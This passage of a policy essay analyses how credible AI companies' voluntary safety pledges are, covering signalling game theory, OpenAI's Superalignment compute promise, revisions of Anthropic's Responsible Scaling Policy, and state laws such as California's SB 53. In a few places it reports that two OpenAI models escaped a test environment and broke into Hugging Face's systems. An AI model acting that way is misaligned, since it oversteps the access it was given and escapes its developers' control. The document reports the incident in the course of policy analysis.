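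In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that states could make threats credible by leaving themselves no choice but to carry them out. Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states avoid doing this because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. The argument is weaker for a testing pledge, since breaking one rarely prevents a catastrophe. But a careful developer might find a dangerous security flaw in its current model, have a fix ready in the next one, and regret having promised to wait six weeks. The small model assumes that an honest sender never wants to break its word. If that is wrong, some honest senders will refuse even a fair and well-enforced pledge.

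Patell and Guest reversed Fearon's game to study restraint. In their version, one state will obtain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcome on all others and stay ahead. It can promise not to use this lead against its rival's sovereignty, and it faces a penalty if it breaks that promise. The rival then decides whether to attack first. If the penalty is at least as large as what an aggressive state would gain by using its lead, both restrained and aggressive states make the promise and keep it, so the promise binds in the small model's sense.

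In the basic version of their game, however, no penalty can separate the types. An aggressive state that declines to promise restraint gets a war, so it would rather make the promise and decide later whether to keep it. A careless developer that declines to pledge, by contrast, can still skip its tests and collect g. The comparison suggests that treating silence harshly has a drawback, because the worse things go for those who decline to promise, the more reason a dishonest sender has to promise too.

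Patell and Guest found one exception. An aggressive state might fear that if it left its lead unused, its rival would later develop powerful AI. The types can separate if the aggressive state would prefer an early war to that outcome, and if the penalty exceeds its gain from using the lead by at least the cost of the war. For example, if the gain is 10 and the war costs 3, the penalty must be at least 13. This condition is demanding because an aggressive state would have to choose to reveal itself and be attacked.

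### Kydd's theory of reassurance

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) develops a theory of how states that distrust each other can use costly signals to build trust, and applies it to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. The signals are costly in the sense that they are risky, since a state that makes a concession suffers only if the other side takes advantage of it.

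*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) presents a version of Kydd's model in which two states meet twice. Each time, they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both defect, each gets 0. A state that cooperates while the other defects gets −1. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it defects while the other cooperates. For a hostile state, these last two payoffs are reversed. Neither state knows whether the other is benign or hostile.

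Suppose each state thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is benign. If they met only once, a benign state would defect, because even if every other benign state cooperated, it would expect 0 from cooperating and 1/3 from defecting. Now suppose they meet twice, with the same stakes each time, and each state takes cooperation in the first meeting as proof of good intentions. A benign state will then cooperate in the first meeting. It still expects 0 from that meeting, but it has a one in three chance of getting 2 from the second, for an expected total of 2/3. If it defected, it would expect 1/3 from the first meeting and nothing from the second, because the other side would no longer trust it.

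A hostile state does the reverse, because it expects 2/3 from defecting at once and only 1/3 from pretending to be benign. If it pretends, it expects to lose 1/3 in the first meeting and gain 2/3 in the second by exploiting a trusting partner. Both types lose the same amount when exploited, but only the hostile state gives up a chance to exploit when it cooperates.

With these payoffs, the signal works if the stakes of the first meeting are between two-thirds and twice those of later ones. If they are only a fifth as large, a hostile state pretends to be benign, because it can expect a payoff of 0.6 by pretending and only about 0.13 by defecting. If they are four times as large, a benign state finds cooperation too risky.

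Kydd concluded that states can find a suitable first step however little they trust each other, as long as they make it small enough. This answers *offensive realists*, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another. They argue that a cooperative gesture is almost always either too risky for a benign state or so safe that a hostile state would make it too. Kydd's logic holds, but the range of suitable first steps can be very narrow. If each state thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the other is benign, then with the same payoffs the first stakes must be between 20 and 25 percent of the later ones. Governments can hardly measure the stakes of a negotiation that precisely, so the offensive realists may be closer to the truth in practice than in theory.

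AI developers could use Kydd's approach by first sharing something of moderate value. For example, two competitors might let each other's staff repeat the safety tests on an existing model before allowing this for an unreleased one. Sharing an obsolete model would prove little, because a careless company would do that too, but a careful company that started with its most advanced model would risk the theft of its best ideas.

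Yoder and Haynes tested the theory with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, who played the game for small sums of money. The experimenters told each player their own type and the odds that their partner was benign. These conditions were better for reassurance than those any real developer or government has, and the chosen stakes and odds also favored cooperation.

The signals worked as Kydd predicted. Benign players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85 percent when it was worth twice as much. Players also trusted cooperative partners more as the stakes rose. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often at intermediate stakes, but much less often than the theory predicts, and even less when they started with little trust. When the chance of a benign partner was one in three, 60 to 80 percent of benign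 pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes.

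## Public safety pledges and what breaking them costs

A public pledge constrains a company only if others would notice a breach and punish the company for it. The company's own staff are usually the first to notice, because they know whether the testers got the time and computing power they needed. They can resign, complain to the directors or talk to reporters. Customers can switch to a competitor, but they see little of what happens before a release. Investors may see more, but they often gain from a breach, since skipping a safety step can bring a product to market sooner. A regulator can demand documents and impose fines only if a law gives it the power, which a voluntary pledge does not. Journalists and watchdog groups can inform people who are able to punish the company, though they can't do so themselves.

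In the small model, p is the chance of a penalty and h is its size. Companies influence both because they write their own pledges. A company can make a breach hard to establish by using vague words or leaving out a date. It can also avoid a breach by writing in exceptions or reserving the right to amend the pledge.

### The wording of two pledges

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control future AI systems more capable than people. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, which AI researchers need for almost every large experiment.

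The promise was less precise than its number and period suggest. The words "secured to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2 percent of the new total. The promise also had no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. In the last case, nobody could establish a breach before the summer of 2027.

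The other pledge comes from version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026). The RSP is a *safety framework*, a company's published policy linking stated dangers in its models to stated safeguards. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

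Anthropic itself judges whether the model is capable enough, how close its competitors are, whether the argument is strong, and whether the lead remains. To prove a breach, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic's executives believed about other companies' unreleased models. Anthropic can also change the RSP. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

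A company with the right to amend a pledge can rewrite it before breaking it, so its audience can penalize only the rewriting. An announced amendment is almost certain to be noticed, but the penalty is probably smaller than it would be for a secret breach. A company that quietly falls short of its pledge faces a low chance of a larger penalty.

An honest company may include exceptions in a safety pledge because it foresees circumstances in which keeping its word would do harm, so exceptions don't prove bad faith. But they also make the pledge safer for a careless company to sign, which makes it harder for observers to tell honest companies from careless ones.

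### Scoring the White House and Seoul commitments

Jennifer Wang and three co-authors made the first comprehensive check of the 2023 White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies, the original 15 and Apple, on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

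The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13. Companies did best where compliance suited them anyway. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and her co-authors attribute to market forces, but only five published safety evaluations. Eleven scored zero on protecting *model weights*, the numerical files that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. (The average for this commitment is 17 percent in the paper's abstract and 23 percent in its results.)

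A report on a model's abilities is also an advertisement, so a careless company will publish one as readily as a careful company. The highest average score, 92 percent for labeling AI-generated audio and images, is misleading because companies that made no audio or image models received credit automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 percent.

The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledge did more to reveal differences between companies than to change their behavior. But Wang and colleagues have no scores from before the pledge, so they cannot show what any company would have done without it.

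The wording also made some commitments easy to keep. The July version covered only models more powerful than anything then available, so a company with weaker models could comply without doing anything. In September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

The scores measure disclosure, so a company that protects its model weights well but keeps the details secret gets no credit. A company can also score high while breaking a promise in another area. OpenAI came first in a study that covered 2024, the year it disbanded its Superalignment team. One of the five indicators it missed was giving enough resources or authority to its trust and safety team.

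In May 2024, companies made further commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories and quotes their promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds. This is an *if-then commitment*, meaning that if a model becomes dangerous in a stated way, the company must have certain safeguards in place or stop. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can make stopping unlikely by setting them high.

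The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks, the part of the pledge outsiders can check most easily. Eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one by late 2025.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 companies that had such frameworks. They worked for SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, and used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33 percent, and Cohere, in last place, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

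These low scores partly reflect a standard that older industries took decades to reach. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could have promised much more without inventing new practices. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development. A company can hardly break a promise to consider something, so p is close to zero.

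Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, so a careless company could score well if its lawyers drafted good documents. Their choice of criteria also affects the ranking. They gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas AI Lab Watch, which used broader evidence, gave them 5 and 20. SaferAI had also helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third.

Eight companies appear in both studies.

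| Company | White House commitments: disclosed evidence of compliance | Seoul commitments: strength of the written framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (Google DeepMind for Seoul) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two scales aren't comparable, but companies that disclosed more also tended to write stronger frameworks. Neither study can show that these companies behaved more safely.

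### OpenAI's promise of computing power

About six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that OpenAI never gave it anything close to the promised compute. The team received a share of the ordinary research budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. When it asked for extra capacity between reviews, executives routinely refused. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

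daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent. That figure is secondhand, and the summary doesn't explain whether it refers to OpenAI's compute in July 2023 or to a larger later total. Given the wording of the promise, the difference could be large. Kahn's sources, however, were comparing the team's share with the July 2023 amount when they said that it fell far short.

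The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other work. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research efforts.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's problems getting compute began. Five said that access got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, in which Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and the team lost its most influential advocate. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, OpenAI may have made the promise sincerely and then lost interest when its internal politics changed. The other account implies that OpenAI failed to honor the promise even while Sutskever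 was there to argue for it. The evidence doesn't settle which is right, but in both cases the promise was too weak to protect the team's budget.

The main consequence for OpenAI was losing staff. At least six safety researchers besides Sutskever and Leike left within a few months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle very advanced AI responsibly. By August, several more people had left, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders (Fortune, 2024). The compute promise can't explain all of these departures, and Sutskever had an obvious reason of his own to leave. Kahn reported no lost customers or investors and no action by a regulator.

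OpenAI had also made it risky for staff to speak. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticized it, and they would also lose the shares if they refused to sign. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. But even an unenforced threat can lower p, because it discourages the people who know most about a breach from speaking. Some of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity for this reason. In its RSP, by contrast, Anthropic promises not to impose agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, which makes its other pledges somewhat easier to enforce.

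### Missing and late safety reports

Anyone can see that a safety report is missing, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could see how much compute its Superalignment team had. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 without a *model card*, a document much like OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

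xAI had earlier published a draft of its framework with specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4's results on tests of cyberattack skills exceeded them. The final version appeared in August, a month after the release, without those thresholds. The timing is suspicious, but xAI may have had technical reasons to drop them, and it could have argued that only a draft existed in July. Stelling and colleagues make a related complaint about the industry in general: when companies change their frameworks without explaining why, outsiders can't distinguish a correction from a retreat.

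The breach was easy to detect, but the only consequence Stelling and colleagues record is the low score they gave xAI's framework, 16 percent, which was slightly below the median. A visible breach does little harm to a company whose customers and investors don't care about model cards. California has since passed a law that allows fines of up to US$1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

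Lateness is harder to judge, partly because a company can miss a deadline only if it has set one. Anthropic's first RSP required evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its latest evaluations were three days late. It said the delay had allowed better testing, and it extended the interval to six months. The delay was trivial, and the company reported it itself. A company that had promised only to test its models "regularly" would have had nothing to admit. Rankings that count admitted lapses may therefore penalize the companies that make the most precise promises.

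### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, before any other AI company had such a framework. It made if-then commitments based on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. If a model could help someone create a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. According to a passage PC Gamer quotes, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind.

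The pledge always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through the earlier versions in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a research blog post for the AI policy organization GovAI. At first, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version required only that a competitor be about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that it would then press the US government for regulation.

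| Version | In effect from | Change in Anthropic's obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic will pause if safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency. |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The exception now covers competitors without equivalent safeguards. Evaluations can be six months apart. |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders. |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic drops the general pledge to pause and adds public goals and regular risk reports. |
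| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. |

Some amendments, such as the one in version 3.2, give outsiders more power over the company. Others were awkwardly timed. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards. On February 10, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk that a model might pursue its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one. Anthropic could appear to have raised the threshold to avoid this requirement, although it had already voluntarily published a report on the risk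 of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that the danger depends on what the whole industry does. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence others. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do, and it no longer promises to do the latter alone.

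Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the accompanying announcement. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so Anthropic had not managed to use the thresholds to persuade others that the risks were real. The US government had moved toward competitiveness and growth, with little progress on safety. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic quoted a report by the research organization RAND that found security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

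Williams and Freund agree that the competitive problem is real, but they set out what was lost. Deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have broken a public pledge and attracted scrutiny, perhaps including action by regulators. Admitting to a serious danger in a risk report and justifying going ahead anyway won't provoke the same reaction. A pause would also have been a credible signal that Anthropic believed its own warnings, and it might have prompted governments to act and so changed the conditions that, in Anthropic's view, make pausing pointless.

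They also argue that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. If competition is the problem, they think the company should campaign harder for regulation.

The argument about careless rivals also can't show that a developer is careful, because every developer can make it and a careless one has the most reason to. If all of them accept it, nobody pauses. Anthropic may still be right that pausing alone would make the world less safe. It acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and it withdrew the pledge before having to choose between pausing and breaking it, so nobody knows which it would have chosen.

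The clearest consequence was lost trust. Some observers complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pause pledge was firmer than its escape clause allowed. If that is right, the company got credit for a stronger promise than it had made. Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favorably after studying it, partly because Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and was open about its reasons. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a pledge the company wouldn't keep. They mention no lost customers, investors or staff.

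Openly amending its pledge seems to have done Anthropic little harm, at least in the first weeks. The harm to the industry may be larger, because many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's and could cite its retreat as a reason to weaken their own.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatories at launch, and the number soon passed 1,200. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it.

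The signatories explained that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Anthropic had given the same reason for dropping the pause pledge, and the letter partly delivers the campaign for regulation that Williams and Freund wanted. But Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signatories do not ask any company to slow down now.

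As a corporate signal, an endorsement is close to cheap talk. Neither company promised to delay a model, spend money or accept an inspection, so there is almost nothing for it to break. If governments did build a system for slowing development, it would presumably bind competitors too, which makes the idea easier to support than a lone pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reports Altman as saying that OpenAI helped shape the text's language. The endorsements may still do the companies a little reputational harm later, since either would look hypocritical if it lobbied against the tools it had asked for.

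Individual employees may have risked more. The copy of the launch-day list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Nearly a quarter withheld their names, which suggests that some feared consequences at work. The risk was probably lowest at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders supported the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by thezvi in favor of the letter, quotes a count in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and Google DeepMind. These percentages are approximate because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

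Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the letter understated the danger. He objected that a reader could take a phrase such as "address emerging risks" to mean today's security failures when a signatory meant human extinction. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. The ambiguity makes the letter less useful for judging signatories' intentions, because people who want very different policies could all sign it.

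The letter is better evidence of what its signatories believe. Many of them can see unreleased work, and they come from rival companies that rarely agree in public. Their shared concern that AI research may soon be automated is informative, even though the letter commits their employers to very little.

### Which pledges changed conduct

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are the best evidence that a voluntary pledge changed what a company did. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) pushed it to build more accurate filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests, which it put into effect in May 2025. This is the company's own account, and it might have built the filters anyway to avoid a scandal. But it had described the safeguards in advance and tied them to a stated danger, and it introduced them when it could no longer rule that danger out. Anthropic also reported that the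 safeguards' cost was reasonable, so the case doesn't show that it would have accepted an expensive delay.

The first RSP may also have changed other companies' policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and by early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had one. The frameworks' spread is well established, but their effect on what companies do to their models is much less certain.

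Eight signatories of the Seoul commitments had published no framework by late 2025. The two papers that counted them report no penalty, so the commitments appear to have been cheap talk for those eight. OpenAI's compute promise differs slightly, because breaking it probably led some of the company's safety researchers to leave. In the small model's terms, it was an empty pledge, because the penalty was too small to make OpenAI keep its word.

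The White House scores don't show whether those commitments changed anything, because nobody measured the companies beforehand. Promises to stop are even harder to assess. OpenAI has pledged that if a model reaches "critical", the highest danger level in its framework, the company will pause development until it has better controls. In July 2026 it disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the critical threshold. When Nolan reported this at the end of the month, OpenAI had restricted access to the unreleased model involved but had not confirmed whether it had reached that level, so outsiders could not tell whether the pledge to pause applied.

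## Pledges backed by law, contract or company structure

Since January 1, 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer that breaks its own published safety framework. OpenAI's promise to pause development at the "critical" level is part of such a framework, so the company could now face a fine as well as a loss of trust if it broke that promise.

In the small model, an outside enforcer can raise h, the penalty, by adding a fine or a court order. It can also raise p, the chance of a penalty, if it has the right to demand documents or question staff. The promise stays weak if the enforcer has reasons not to act, or if the company can rewrite the promise before breaking it.

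### State laws that enforce a company's own framework

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill the year before (Goodwin, 2025). SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above US$500 million in the previous year. Under the law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk or its own compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty is up to US$1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

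Under SB 53, the company still writes its own promise. The law lists ten topics that a framework must address, such as danger thresholds and the security of model weights, but it sets no thresholds and doesn't require any promise to pause. A company can also withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did with its general pledge to pause, if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a very low floor, because a company only has to choose a plan, change it when necessary, and not violate it or lie about it. The threat of a fine may also encourage lawyers to make the plan vaguer.

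Johnston's group made the first public allegation of a breach in February 2026. It claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it also told Fortune that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had explained that it needed the extra safeguards only if the model could also act on its own over long periods. OpenAI therefore settled how to interpret its commitment on the day of the alleged breach. Under a voluntary pledge, the company's interpretation would have been final, but a court can now reject it.

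New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines from US$10 million to US$1 million for a first violation and from US$30 million to US$3 million for later ones. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 315 goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring an annual independent audit of each large developer's compliance.

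| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (audits from January 1, 2028) |
| Who can enforce it | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new state oversight office | Attorney General |
| Maximum fine | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million, then US$3 million for each later violation | US$1 million, then US$3 million for each later violation |
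| Main help with detection | Whistleblower protection, and incident reports within 15 days | Incident reports within 72 hours | Annual independent audit |

The laws may do more to help detect broken pledges than to increase the penalty for breaking them. SB 53 protects employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not use contracts to stop them from reporting a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the company's own managers, and may not retaliate against them for doing so. Exit agreements like OpenAI's old ones, which threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares, would now be much riskier to use against these employees. But the protection doesn't cover talking to reporters, which is how most of the evidence about OpenAI's compute promise came out.

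Audits don't depend on anyone complaining. From 2028, developers in Illinois will face an annual audit, which could reveal whether they skipped tests they had promised to run. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, lists failure to obtain the audit as a separate violation. How much this raises p will depend on what auditors are allowed to see. The Daily Herald reported that, after hearing concerns from Anthropic and others, lawmakers amended the bill to clarify what the audit should include and how it should protect companies' proprietary information.

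California's reporting rules have a known gap. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model must report it as a critical incident if somebody dies or is injured. A model that escapes and breaks into another company's computers usually doesn't count, unless it does enormous damage or deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the reporting requirement did not apply, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily.

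Federal action could also weaken all three laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. A developer that dislikes its obligations can therefore lobby Congress to replace them with weaker ones.

### Whether the fines could deter a large developer

California can fine a company under SB 53 only if its revenue exceeded US$500 million in the previous year, or about US$1.4 million a day. The maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of these companies. A developer with revenue of US$20 billion a year would take in the amount of the fine in less than half an hour.

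Suppose this larger developer could release a new model six weeks early by skipping its tests, and the model would add 5 percent to its revenue during those weeks. It would gain about US$115 million. If it had a one in two chance of being penalized, the penalty would have to be about US$230 million to offset this gain. California could reach that figure only by proving 230 separate violations, each serious enough for the maximum fine. The fines in New York's original act were also far too small.

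The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the European Union's AI Act with the California and New York laws, because the Act also makes developers assess and disclose risks. The Act differs in its penalties. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the example, 3 percent is US$600 million, which would be enough. The fines are also for breaching duties set by the Act itself, so a company can't reduce its exposure simply by promising less.

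A lawsuit can harm a company more than the resulting fine, because it exposes internal documents and may produce an official finding that the company misled people. California's case against OpenAI is the first large test. The state opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and then subpoenaed the company, as its Attorney General announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November 2026, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

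These are allegations, and OpenAI may defeat them. A public nuisance claim concerns harm to the public and does not require a broken pledge, so a developer can't protect itself from one by writing a cautious framework. It can, however, avoid liability for deceptive safety claims by making none. If California wins on the deception claim, careless companies will have a new reason to keep quiet about safety, and the claims that others still make will become somewhat more believable.

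### OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust

A company can also bind itself by giving someone else power over it. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it left the nonprofit's board in control and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI meant the cap to weaken the temptation to put profit before safety. But a hundredfold return is still a strong temptation, and the cap would have taken effect only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable.

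OpenAI's board had the legal power to enforce the company's mission, but the staff revolt over Sam Altman's dismissal showed that this power was hard to use because the consequences could be too damaging.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit kept control, but investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The earlier cap was one of OpenAI's best-known financial promises, and the company removed it just as it was becoming relevant.

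OpenAI could not restructure on its own, however. State attorneys general can go to court to protect a charity's purpose, and California's attorney general spent a year and a half examining OpenAI's first plan and then a revised one. According to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he secured concessions ensuring that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritize safety. He and Delaware's attorney general had also written to OpenAI's board about recent deaths among chatbot users. In the letter, quoted by MLex, they said that OpenAI's charitable mission requires it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this.

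OpenAI's structure therefore has an outside enforcer, which a voluntary framework lacks. A private person may find it much harder to enforce. Elon Musk, for example, lost his lawsuit over the nonprofit mission. The promise is also difficult for the officials to enforce, because a company can claim to have "prioritized" safety after almost any decision. An outsider would struggle to prove a breach unless the internal records were very damaging.

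Anthropic gave a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it consults before amending its RSP. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special class of shares that lets them choose some of its directors, and eventually a majority. They can't fine the company, but directors they appoint could replace its chief executive. They are also better placed than a regulator to learn that Anthropic is about to break a promise.

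The Trust's weakness is that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change it without the trustees' consent, as Anthropic disclosed in 2023. Investors who agree with one another can therefore overrule the trustees or remove their powers, although the trustees are there partly to resist pressure from investors. Anthropic is also not a charity, so no attorney general has the kind of power over it that the attorneys general of California and Delaware have over OpenAI. If the trustees forced out a popular chief executive, they might face a revolt like the one OpenAI's board faced.

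### The windfall clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors proposed a *windfall clause*, a commitment by AI developers to share a large part of any extreme profits with society. Because the commitment would be a contract, a court could order the company to pay what it had promised, which is a much better remedy than a small fine. Breaches should also be fairly easy to detect because profits on that scale are hard to hide, although a company might shift them to a subsidiary that never signed.

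The clause costs nothing until the windfall arrives. Suppose a developer sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning a US$1 trillion windfall and promises to give away half. It gives up an expected US$500 million, none of it due for years, and may gain a great deal of goodwill immediately. A developer that thinks the windfall impossible expects to give up nothing. The clause also commits a careless developer to the same share as a careful one, so signing is better evidence of a company's generosity, or of its doubts about ever getting rich, than of its safety practices.

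By the time the clause took effect, the company would be rich enough to fight it in court for years or to press governments to cancel it. The proposal therefore needs extensive legal safeguards.

### A model of voluntary but binding commitments

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied another kind of agreement in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model, two developers race for a large prize over about 100 rounds, working either safely or unsafely in each round. Safe work is slower and more expensive, but unsafe work may cause a disaster that costs the developer responsible everything it has gained. Before the race, each can offer to work safely throughout, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree.

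The developers can follow five strategies:

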